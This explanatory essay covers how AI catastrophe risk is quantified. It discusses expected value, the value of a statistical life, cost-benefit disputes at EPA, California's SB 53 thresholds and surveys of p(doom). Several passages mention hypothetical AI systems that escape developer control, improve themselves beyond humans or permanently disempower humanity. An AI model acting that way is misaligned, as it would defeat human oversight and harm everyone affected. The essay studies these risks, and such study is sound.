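# Putting numbers on AI catastrophe: the value of life, the probability of disaster, and the objections to the calculations

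## What is being multiplied when AI risk is calculated?

Governments regularly decide how much to spend on preventing deaths from polluted air, unsafe roads and disease. To do so, they estimate how likely a harm is, how much of it a measure would prevent, and what people would give up to avoid it. Some economists, philosophers and AI researchers now apply the same method to the possibility that artificial intelligence causes a disaster for all of humanity. The inputs are far less certain for AI, and changing them can change the answer enormously.

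One of those inputs, the probability, was publicly debated in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He called the risk from existing models low. The worry was a future system that improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. A BBC report carried by Nairobi Law Monthly noted that he did not explain how such a system would attack humanity.

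Politicians took up the number within a day. Darren Jones, a former UK minister, cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI, according to a Sky News story on Gaydio, *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, faced questions about it in the Commons (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). The computer scientist Wendy Hall suggested that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" from companies preparing to go public (PinkNews, *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, 2026). The engineer Jake Gold objected to the figure itself in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He argued that researchers who want to warn the public should do so without a made-up probability, because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track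 record of predicting one.

The dispute was partly about how to interpret Hubinger's 10% figure. Inside an AI lab, such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), but people outside heard it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of disaster for the next generation of aircraft.

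Gold is right that a warning needs no number, but it is harder to choose between precautions without one. A research programme, a year's delay and an outright ban cost very different amounts, and it is difficult to defend one over another without at least a rough idea of how likely the disaster is. Even an accurate figure of 10% would not settle the choice, because probability is only one of the quantities in the calculation.

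### Expected value

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a farmer's crop is worth $40,000 and there is a one-in-twenty chance that frost destroys it, the expected loss is 0.05 × $40,000 + 0.95 × $0 = $2,000. In any one year the farmer loses either $40,000 or nothing, and $2,000 is the average loss over many such years.

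Now suppose that covering the crop would cut the chance of losing it from 5% to 1%. The expected loss falls to $400, so the covers are worth $1,600 a year to a farmer who cares only about the average.

The calculation can also be done in reverse, to find how likely frost must be before a precaution is worth buying. Covers that cost $800 and remove four-fifths of the risk pay for themselves whenever the chance of frost is above the break-even probability of 2.5%, because 0.025 × 0.8 × $40,000 is $800. A farmer unsure whether the chance is 5% or 15% can buy the covers without settling the question. This is the most natural use for a figure like Hubinger's, which was only a lower bound. Someone who accepts it can ask whether a given precaution breaks even below 10%.

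### Two meanings of probability

The farmer's 5% could come from a weather record showing frost in five of the last hundred springs. Probability in this sense is a long-run frequency, and other people can check it. *Not Even Wrong*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who worked through parish death records in 1662 and found that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could redo the count, then use the next year's records to check whether the rate still held.

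Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief, a measure of how confident one person is given what that person knows. It cannot be a frequency, because there is no set of past civilisations that built superintelligence in which to count how many died out. Degrees of belief still obey rules. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance must give survival 90%, and cannot give extinction by 2030 a higher chance than extinction by 2036. One traditional way to measure such a belief is to ask what odds the person would accept in a bet, but this fails for human extinction because nobody would be alive to collect. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10% to 20%, said of people who offer such estimates that "they're just giving you their gut feeling", in a CNN interview quoted by Scribner (2026) in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

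Critics object that the multiplication works the same way with either kind of probability. The Cosmos Institute essay argues that if someone puts the risk at 30%, neither a catastrophe nor its absence would show the figure to be wrong, since the estimate allowed for both. On this view, the number is either a loose heuristic that has no place in an expected-value calculation or a serious input that should meet the standards of one. The choice may be less stark, because a loose heuristic could be enough to decide on a precaution that breaks even at a probability of one in a million. If the precaution breaks even at 9%, the difference between a guess and a measurement matters a great deal. The objection is strongest when the break-even point falls within the range of honest disagreement about the probability.

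### The probability of what?

Hubinger's figure was for a specific outcome, the death of all humans, within ten years. Many other figures lack a specific outcome, a time limit, or both. These figures are usually called p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios listed his figure beside Hinton's and Hubinger's as an echo of the same position, although his wording could also cover futures in which billions of people survive.

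These words can refer to at least four different outcomes. The mildest is a harm event, such as an attack with an AI-designed weapon that kills dozens of people, a disaster on the scale of a plane crash. A forecaster could think such an event nearly certain and extinction very unlikely. The second is a global catastrophe, which kills a large share of humanity. Thresholds vary, but one raised in an online discussion of these terms, *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)*, is a tenth of the population, or about 830 million people today. Most people would survive, and their descendants might rebuild. The third is extinction, which leaves nobody to rebuild. The fourth, permanent disempowerment, need not kill anybody. People go on living, perhaps comfortably, but AI systems hold the power and humanity never gets it back.

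Existential catastrophe, a term that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers both extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People disagree about what counts as such a loss. Participants in *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)* considered a future in which AI systems leave humanity the Solar System and keep the rest of the reachable universe for themselves. Under one reading of Bostrom's definition, that is an existential catastrophe, but to many people it would not feel like doom. A person could therefore consistently put the probability of doom at 20% and that of existential catastrophe above 90%. Some participants thought Bostrom was wrong to put such a future in the same class as everyone's death, and others had always treated the two terms as synonyms. In a calculation, using one term consistently matters more than which term is chosen. An analyst who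 takes a probability from a survey about existential catastrophe and multiplies it by eight billion deaths may be calculating the loss from an event the respondents did not have in mind.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and if that happens "then most people could die". Christiano expects the loss of control but describes mass death only as a possibility. Both claims assume that someone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, so an analyst has to multiply the probability of either outcome by the chance of that happening before using it in the overall calculation.

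### What a life counts for

Comparing deaths with costs requires a common unit, and governments usually use money. Economists use a figure called the value of a statistical life, or VSL. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the standard illustration. In it, 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Across the whole group, that would mean one fewer expected death. Together they would pay 100,000 × $100, or $10 million, which is the VSL. Dividing the average payment of $100 by the risk reduction of 1/100,000 gives the same answer.

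The $10 million VSL is a rate of exchange between money and small risks of death, not the price of any particular person's life. EPA stresses that it does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular individual, and has proposed replacing the term with "value of mortality risk reduction" because the old one misleads people. Someone who pays $100 to avoid a tiny risk may not have $10 million to pay to avoid certain death, and might refuse any sum offered in exchange for dying. Analysts use the VSL when nobody yet knows whose lives a policy will save. They calculate the benefit as the VSL times the expected number of deaths avoided, as *Valuation of Mortality Risk Attributable to Climate Change* sets out. In that paper's example, 10,000 people would each pay €200 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, which makes the VSL €2 million. The figure therefore depends on what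 people are willing and able to pay.

Health economists often count years of life instead of deaths. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life weighted by its quality, on a scale where perfect health is 1 and being dead is 0. Ten years with a condition that reduces quality of life by three-tenths come to seven QALYs. By this measure, a child's death is a greater loss than a ninety-year-old's, whereas EPA recommends one VSL for everyone regardless of age. QALYs also count improvements that don't prevent a death, such as relief from chronic pain. This is useful in the case of AI because slowing the technology down might delay better medicine.

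Neither the value of a statistical life (VSL) nor the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is well suited to measuring permanent disempowerment. If nobody dies, the VSL times the number of deaths is zero, and a healthy population without power over its future loses few QALYs. An analyst who thinks this outcome is nearly as bad as extinction has to assign it a value directly.

### The template, and Gowers's eight million lives

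The pieces fit together as the farmer's did. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe if nobody takes the precaution, *r* the share of that risk which the precaution removes, and *V* the value of what would be lost. Then

benefit = *p* × *r* × *V*

and the precaution is worth buying if the benefit exceeds its cost, *C*. The cost includes money and effort, and also any benefits forgone, such as cures that arrive later because development slowed. The break-even probability is *C* divided by *r* × *V*. Where a precaution bears on several endpoints, the analyst adds up a separate term for each, taking care not to count the same deaths twice.

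In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, published in October 2026, the mathematician Timothy Gowers gave a very short version of this calculation. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety and had founded an institute to bring other mathematicians into the field. Gowers agreed to join its advisory panel, though he said he had no expertise and was very uncertain about the risk. He reasoned that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the work is surely worth doing, since "the expected number of lives saved is over eight million" (Gowers, 2026).

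The world population is about 8.3 billion, and a thousandth of that is 8.3 million, so the arithmetic holds if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If it means a thousandth of the existing risk, a 10% risk would fall only to 9.99%, and the expected saving would be 830,000 lives. People easily confuse the two readings, which changes the result by a factor of ten here and by more when the starting risk is lower.

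Gowers states the cut in absolute terms, so *p* and *r* never appear separately, but the calculation still depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. If the risk is 10%, as Hubinger estimates, the mathematicians have to remove a hundredth of it. If it is 0.2%, they have to remove half, and if it is below 0.1%, the cut is impossible. Gowers assumes, with the word "if", that a few dozen or a few hundred mathematicians could manage even the hundredth.

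The calculation also leaves out cost. This hardly matters for this precaution, which requires some salaries and leaves some theorems unproved. But according to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety, at least in the short term. A treaty would have a larger *r* and a much larger *C*, because the cost would include all the benefits AI might have brought in the meantime.

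*V* is also unsettled. Gowers counts only the number of lives. Those 8.3 million expected lives are worth $83 trillion at the EPA's illustrative $10 million each, or about €17 trillion at €2 million each. If we count years instead, and suppose that the average person has forty left, the saving is about 330 million life-years. None of these figures includes people not yet born, and counting future generations would give a far larger total.

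The EPA's example and Gowers's also involve different kinds of gamble. In the EPA's, 100,000 people each face a slightly lower risk of death, and over many such policies the number of deaths avoided will be close to the expected number. In Gowers's, the mathematicians' work makes no difference to humanity's survival in 999 cases out of 1,000, and in the remaining case it saves everybody. Treating that gamble as equal in value to saving eight million people for certain is a further assumption.

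## Is it legitimate to put numbers on lives and risks in public policy?

### From lives to risks

The economist Thomas Schelling opened his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* with a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. Strangers will send her money. But hardly anyone will donate if a shortage of tax revenue causes Massachusetts hospitals to deteriorate and slightly more patients to die each year. Nobody can say in advance who those patients will be. Schelling thought governments could weigh money against these statistical lives without deciding what the girl's life is worth.

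When Schelling took up the question, economists often valued a life at the earnings that death cut short, which makes a retired person's life worth nothing. He asked instead how much the people at risk would give up to reduce that risk, since they are the ones who might die and they usually pay for the protection through taxes or prices. Banzhaf (2014), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life*, argues that Schelling hoped to avoid the moral problem of valuing life by valuing risk, and that later policy fights show he only made it worse. The name "value of statistical life," which EPA has proposed replacing, is a large part of the reason.

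The US Air Force had already run into this problem with an ejection system for its pilots, which it expected to spend $80 million designing. Jack Carlson, a student of Schelling's, allowed for cost overruns and upkeep and assumed that the system would save one to three pilots a year. He calculated that by going ahead, the Air Force had valued a pilot's life at no less than $1.17 million to $9.0 million, depending on the assumptions, according to Conversable Economist's *The Origins of the Value of a Statistical Life Concept* (2014). The Air Force's manual on ejecting implied a much lower figure. Both figures were lower bounds, so they could both be right, but nobody in the Air Force had deliberately chosen either one.

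### What dangerous jobs pay

People rarely buy small reductions in the risk of death directly, but employers often have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs. Suppose two jobs are identical except that one kills 6 in every 100,000 workers a year and the other kills 2, and the riskier job pays $480 a year more. Each worker in the riskier job accepts $480 for an extra risk of 4 in 100,000, so the value of a statistical life is $480 ÷ 0.00004, or $12 million. Among 25,000 such workers, there will be one extra death a year on average, and together they receive an extra $12 million.

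Real jobs never differ only in their danger, so economists collect the wages of thousands of workers and fit an equation to them:

annual pay = *a* + *b* × (deaths per 100,000 workers) + the effects of education, experience, region and so on

If *b* is $120, each additional death per 100,000 workers is associated with $120 of extra pay, so the VSL is again $120 × 100,000, or $12 million.

This only works if the equation captures everything else that affects pay. Dangerous jobs are often noisy and exhausting too, and if the data don't record that, some of the pay for discomfort will look like pay for risk. Workers may also not know how dangerous the job is, or may have no better offer. And people who choose risky work may mind risk less than others do. Surveys that ask people directly what they would pay to reduce a risk avoid some of these problems, but respondents often give nearly the same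 answer for a risk of 1 in 10,000 as for 1 in 100,000. Researchers can at least compare many studies. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) cites an OECD review of 277 valuation studies from 49 countries.

US agencies have settled on values somewhat above $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) set a figure of $9.1 million for 2012, the average of nine wage studies. The department has since raised it to $14.2 million for 2025 to account for rising prices and incomes, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date. EPA has used about $11.7 million, according to a New York Times figure repeated in The Independent's *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life* (2026).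 Britain's Department for Transport, which relies more on surveys than on wages, uses a little over £2 million for a road death, about a fifth of the American figure. A crash barrier that costs $10 million and prevents one death would therefore pass a cost-benefit test in the United States but not in Britain.

### Every safety decision implies a value

The strongest argument for stating a number openly is that decisions about safety spending imply one anyway. If a highway agency turns down a $5 million barrier that would prevent one death, and has no other reason to object to it, the agency has valued preventing that death at less than $5 million. Another agency might require factories to install filters at $50 million for each death prevented. Moving $50 million from the filters to the barriers would prevent ten deaths and allow one, a net saving of nine lives. Even humane and careful agencies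 can miss the chance to save those lives if nobody compares their decisions.

In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected published estimates for 587 American life-saving measures, from vaccinations to pollution controls, and adjusted them to show the net cost of saving one year of life. The results ranged from measures that saved more money than they cost to measures that cost over $10 billion per life-year. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. The following year, Tengs and John Graham looked at 185 measures on which the country was spending about $21.4 billion a year and saving some 56,700 lives. They calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures could have saved about 60,200 more.

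That last figure is probably too high. Critics, including the law professor Lisa Heinzerling, pointed out that many of the expensive toxin controls in the data were proposals that no agency had ever put into effect, so there was no money to move. And when a regulator relaxes a rule, the money a chemical company saves on filters doesn't go to a vaccination clinic. There can also be good reasons to spend more on preventing some deaths than others, for instance when the victims had no say in the risk. But it's hard to think of one that would justify spending a hundred times as much, and even if Tengs and Graham overestimated the figure by a factor of ten, the inconsistency would still lead to thousands of avoidable deaths a year.

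### Reactors that had never melted down

Analysts can count road deaths because they happen every day, but they couldn't estimate the risk of a reactor meltdown this way in the early 1970s. The US was building dozens of nuclear power stations and had no record of a major accident at one. The Atomic Energy Commission still wanted an estimate of the probability of a meltdown, so it hired a team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The team's *Reactor Safety Study* came out in 1975.

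The team had no meltdowns to count, but it had records of how often pumps, valves and pipes failed. It drew event trees, diagrams that start with one failure and branch at each safety system depending on whether that system works. If, to use made-up numbers, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, emergency cooling fails one time in 100, and the containment building then fails one time in 10, multiplying the three gives a large release of radiation once in a million reactor-years. The team worked out each system's failure rate from those of its parts in the same way. It estimated the chance of a core melting, with or without a release, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

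The study's summary presented the results with far too much confidence. It compared the danger from a hundred reactors to that from meteorites. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the method was sound, that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and that nobody could tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

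The assessment was also weak on single events that knock out several safeguards at once. If two backup pumps each fail one time in 100, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail one time in 10,000. But if a flood that drowns both pumps happens one time in 1,000, the chance of losing both is about ten times higher. In March 1975 a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the cables serving many of the plant's safety systems. In 2011 a tsunami disabled the backup power for several reactors at Fukushima. By then the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years. At 1 in 20,000, fewer than one core should have melted, but five had suffered severe damage, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The comparison is rough, because Rasmussen's team studied two American designs and the three Fukushima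 accidents had one cause, but it suggests the estimate was too low for the world's reactors as a whole.

Yet the study was useful. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk. Two months after the commission withdrew its endorsement, a stuck valve and confused operators led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Regulators used the method more after that, which was possible because they had records of how pumps and valves had performed. No comparable records exist yet for the ways an AI system might escape control.

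### Objections to the common unit

Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Heinzerling made the best-known case against all this in *Priceless* (2004). They argued that lives, health and nature have no meaningful price, and that inventing one makes political choices look falsely scientific. They also argued that every statistical death is the death of a real person, and that a company that causes one has wronged that person, however much its customers saved. They worried, too, that benefits nobody can price tend to drop out of the total. In 2005, they and Rachel Massey reviewed three older decisions, including the removal of lead from petrol, and argued that a cost-benefit analysis at the time would have got all three wrong.

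By 1985 EPA had better evidence on what lead does to children, and its cost-benefit analysis found benefits far above the costs and helped speed up the phase-out. The lead case fits Ackerman and Heinzerling's complaint about benefits that nobody has measured yet, but it doesn't show that measuring them was a mistake.

They are right that a government can protect people without pricing lives. Under the US Clean Air Act, EPA sets its main air quality standards at the level needed to protect health, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the agency may not consider cost in setting them. As Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains, EPA compares costs with health benefits because of presidential orders dating back to Carter and Reagan, which courts don't enforce. But refusing every trade-off also caused problems. In 1970 Congress told EPA to limit hazardous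 pollutants with an "ample margin of safety". For many of them the only safe level seemed to be zero, and by 1990 the agency had issued just eight standards. Congress then told it to require what the cleanest plants in each industry were already achieving. This didn't put a price on life either, but it did bring cost back in, because what the cleanest plants achieve depends on what somebody was willing to pay for.

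The objection about wealth is harder to answer, because it follows from the theory itself. Take someone with wealth *w* and a probability *p* of dying this year, who gets no satisfaction from money left behind. If *u*(*w*) is how good life is at that level of wealth, and *u*′(*w*) is how much one more dollar would improve it, then

VSL = *u*(*w*) ÷ [(1 − *p*) × *u*′(*w*)]

The value of a statistical life (VSL) rises with wealth because wealth makes life better and makes each extra dollar matter less. A banker will pay more than a cleaner to avoid the same risk, so an analyst who simply added up what people would pay would favor cleaning the air where bankers live.

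Agencies avoid this problem at home by using one average for everybody. That doesn't work as well across borders. In 1995 a chapter written for the UN's climate panel valued deaths in rich countries at least ten times as highly as deaths in poor ones, and several governments objected. The same choice comes up with any danger whose victims would be spread around the world. An analyst can correct for wealth by giving more weight to a poorer person's dollar, and in 2023 the White House budget office proposed doing so. Under its formula, a dollar to someone on half the median income would count for about $2.60. Kip Viscusi, who pioneered the wage studies, objected in *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* that such weights stop cost-benefit analysis from being a test of efficiency. President Trump later rescinded the guidance.

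A total also doesn't show who was in danger. A measure that removes a 1% risk from 1,000 people prevents ten deaths, and so does one that removes a risk of 1 in 100,000 from a million people. An agency with a single VSL values the two equally, although many people would want to help the thousand at higher risk first. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, by Matthew Adler, James Hammitt and Nicolas Treich (2014), compares the VSL with social welfare functions, which convert each person's situation into a level of wellbeing and then combine the levels. A utilitarian function adds them up, while a prioritarian one gives extra weight to the worse off before adding. The paper shows that these methods need not rank safety measures as the VSL does, and that they can differ over wealth, over people already at high risk, and over whether many deaths at once are worse than the same number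 spread out.

Each of these alternatives still needs a number for how much more a poor person's gain counts than a rich person's, or a young person's than an old one's, and people will argue about that number. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to value a child's life at twice an adult's, up to about $26 million, and in February 2026 it went back to one value for all ages, according to the website PolicyRisk. Because these values are explicit, people who dislike either policy can see what they disagree with.

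### EPA stops pricing cleaner air

On 15 January 2026, EPA published new emission limits for gas turbines, most of which generate electricity. Turbines give off nitrogen oxides, which react in the air to form ozone and fine particles. Both can shorten people's lives. When the agency proposed a stricter version of the rule in 2024, it estimated the long-term health benefits at up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The final version has no such estimate because EPA had decided to stop putting a dollar value on reductions in fine particles and ozone, in this rule and later rules.

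In the economic analysis that accompanied the rule, EPA (2026) argued that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". It listed many sources of doubt, including how deaths rise with exposure, whether very low concentrations do any harm, and how to value the deaths. It especially criticized the shortcut of multiplying each ton of pollution by a national average benefit, which treats a ton as equally harmful everywhere. American air has become much cleaner, and EPA said the effects of further improvement were harder to estimate. It would keep counting tons of emissions, and would resume estimating benefits in dollars once it was confident in the modelling.

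The agency did not apply the same standard to costs. Its rule loosened the limit for a new type of efficient turbine. EPA didn't know how many would be built, so it assumed two to four every five years. Discounting future savings at 3% a year, it estimated that the rule would save companies a net $33.8 million with two turbines and $87.0 million with four. EPA's yearly emission estimates for 2027 to 2032 add up to a fall in nitrogen oxides of about 765 tons with two turbines and a rise of about 220 tons with four. The agency could not say whether the rule would make the air cleaner or dirtier over those years, yet it reported the savings in dollars to three significant figures. The savings also cover 30 years of fuel for each turbine, while the emission estimates stop in 2032.

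Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, replied within weeks. Bryan Hubbell, who co-wrote the reply with Krupnick, used to lead the EPA team that built the agency's software for estimating health benefits, so he was partly defending his own work. They said EPA had been reporting its uncertainty for decades. The software gives a range and a central figure for every estimate. When the National Academies asked for a better account of the link between fine particles and deaths, the agency formally asked experts how unsure they were and used the answers in dozens of analyses. It often published two estimates of deaths from particles, drawn from two large studies, and warned readers not to average them.

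On low concentrations, they pointed out that an air quality standard is a policy decision about an adequate margin of safety, and that most of the evidence shows no level below which particles are harmless. They defended counting side benefits, such as the lives saved by the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit of 1974, which was meant to save fuel. They also noted that the turbine analysis has only a few lines on the uncertainty of its costs. They said less about EPA's best point, which concerns the national average per ton. A ton released upwind of a city does more harm than one released over empty land, which is a good reason to model the places separately or publish a wider range.

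A spokeswoman defending EPA also made an argument that sounds a lot like the one in *Priceless*, saying that "dollars and cents don't define" what the health benefits are worth. Caroline Cecot, a law professor, quotes the remark in The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026). She argues that declining to price a large benefit isn't neutral when the costs are still in dollars, because the benefit then carries less weight. Leaving lives unpriced here is likely to make them count for less, which is the opposite of what Ackerman and Heinzerling wanted.

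Criticism also came from the right. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, objected that the decision removes cost-benefit analysis from rules where it had shown benefits well above costs. Six environmental and health groups sued in March 2026, complaining that EPA counted industry's costs and ignored the value of cleaner air, according to NRDC's *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life*. The oil and gas industry challenged the rule too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026). The lawsuits may not settle the argument about pricing, since the turbine limits did not legally depend on weighing costs against health. *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig on the repeal of limits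 on mercury from power plants, suggests that judges may still ask why an agency with tools for estimating health benefits did not use them.

The turbine rule is small. Much more was at stake when EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for cars and power plants later in the year. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that those repeals, together with a planned weakening of other vehicle standards, would cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. For power plants alone, it estimated that the lost health benefits would be more than double the savings EPA had claimed. These are modelled figures from an institute that had already taken a side, and the true number of deaths could be a good deal lower. But the lost health benefits from the power plant repeal would have to be less than half the estimate before EPA's claimed savings exceeded them,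 and readers can work that out only if someone publishes a number.

So uncertainty was a poor reason to drop this estimate. Suppose a rule costs $20 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $5 million and $600 million. A minister who sees that range knows that the rule is probably worth having but might not be. Without the range, the minister would know only what the rule costs. Leaving out the number does no harm if the decision would be the same anywhere in the range, but then the uncertainty doesn't matter either. When the range is too wide to guide a decision, an analyst can still work out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost, as with the farmer's frost covers. However, the reply to EPA relies on decades of research into air pollution and death, and that research doesn't support the probabilities people put on AI catastrophe.

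### California's fifty deaths

California has already written numerical thresholds for AI disasters into law, without trying to estimate how likely such disasters are. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

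The thresholds determine what companies have to plan for and report. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize for the state the risks from using their models internally. A developer has 15 days to report such a harm, or 24 hours if it discovers an imminent danger of death or serious injury. None of these duties requires multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy, and notes that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

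Fifty deaths is a very low threshold by the standards of most AI risk estimates, comparable to the toll of a plane crash and far below a tenth of humanity. Under this definition, a developer that foresees 60 deaths and one that foresees human extinction both face a catastrophic risk. That is reasonable for a reporting law, but it makes the definition useless for deciding how much to spend on prevention. Humanity's permanent disempowerment might not count if nobody was hurt and no property was lost.

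The two thresholds also imply a rough exchange rate. A billion dollars divided by 50 people is $20 million each, somewhat above the Transportation Department's $14.2 million, even though the 50 can include people who are injured and survive. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and a later Assembly analysis lists the present 50. The dollar figure stayed at $1 billion, so the change doubled the implied value of each person from $10 million to $20 million. Probably no legislator intended this. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers, but the definition of catastrophic risk is not on the list for review.

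## Where do the published probabilities of AI catastrophe come from?

Analysts get most published probabilities of AI catastrophe by asking people for a number, because there are no past catastrophes to count and no failure rates to multiply together. A few analysts instead build an estimate from a chain of premises, and more recently researchers have asked AI models too. The typical answers range from one in a million to more than one in two, largely because the questions describe different disasters and set different deadlines, or none.

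### Extinction or disempowerment, with no deadline

The best-known survey figure, 5%, comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). In October 2023 they emailed about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal the year before, and 2,778 replied. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and 1,321 gave their probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

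This question has no deadline, so a researcher who expects AI to wipe out humanity in 2300 should count that in full. Comparing the 5% with Hubinger's ten-year figure therefore requires guessing when the respondents thought disaster would come. Another 655 researchers answered a version limited to the next 100 years, and their median was also 5%, with a mean of 14.4%.

In November 2026 a psychologist put the original question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the same range for the human researchers, by Kauk's calculation, was 0% to 70%. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher answers. Kauk estimates 7.0% for a typical model at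 the cheap end of the market and 13.2% for one at the expensive end.

### Extinction by 2100

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, estimated the probability of catastrophe by specific dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that they included 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects, and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and wrote out their reasons. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

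The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%. The superforecasters' was 0.38%, about an eighth as much. For extinction by 2030, the experts' median was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%. The two groups argued for months but remained almost as far apart, and the institute later set up a smaller structured debate between sceptics and concerned experts to find out why.

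Answers differed much more within each group than the medians did between groups. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero probability for 2100, the highest figure was about 100 billion times the lowest. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' answers were scattered between roughly one in a thousand and near certainty. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is therefore a poor description of what most of them think.

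Forecasters on the website Metaculus give estimates close to those of the tournament's experts. In March 2026, the forecasters' mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, and AI accounted for about three of those five percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

### The death of a tenth of humanity

The same institute now surveys a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month, and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the ninth survey, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

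The experts answered for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the expert medians:

| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
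| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarizes this as a fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. When the experts didn't have to assume any particular speed, their medians were 0.3%, 2% and 5%. Each figure applies only to its own scenario, so an analyst who used the 10% for a world in which rapid progress is only one possibility would overstate the experts' estimate of the risk.

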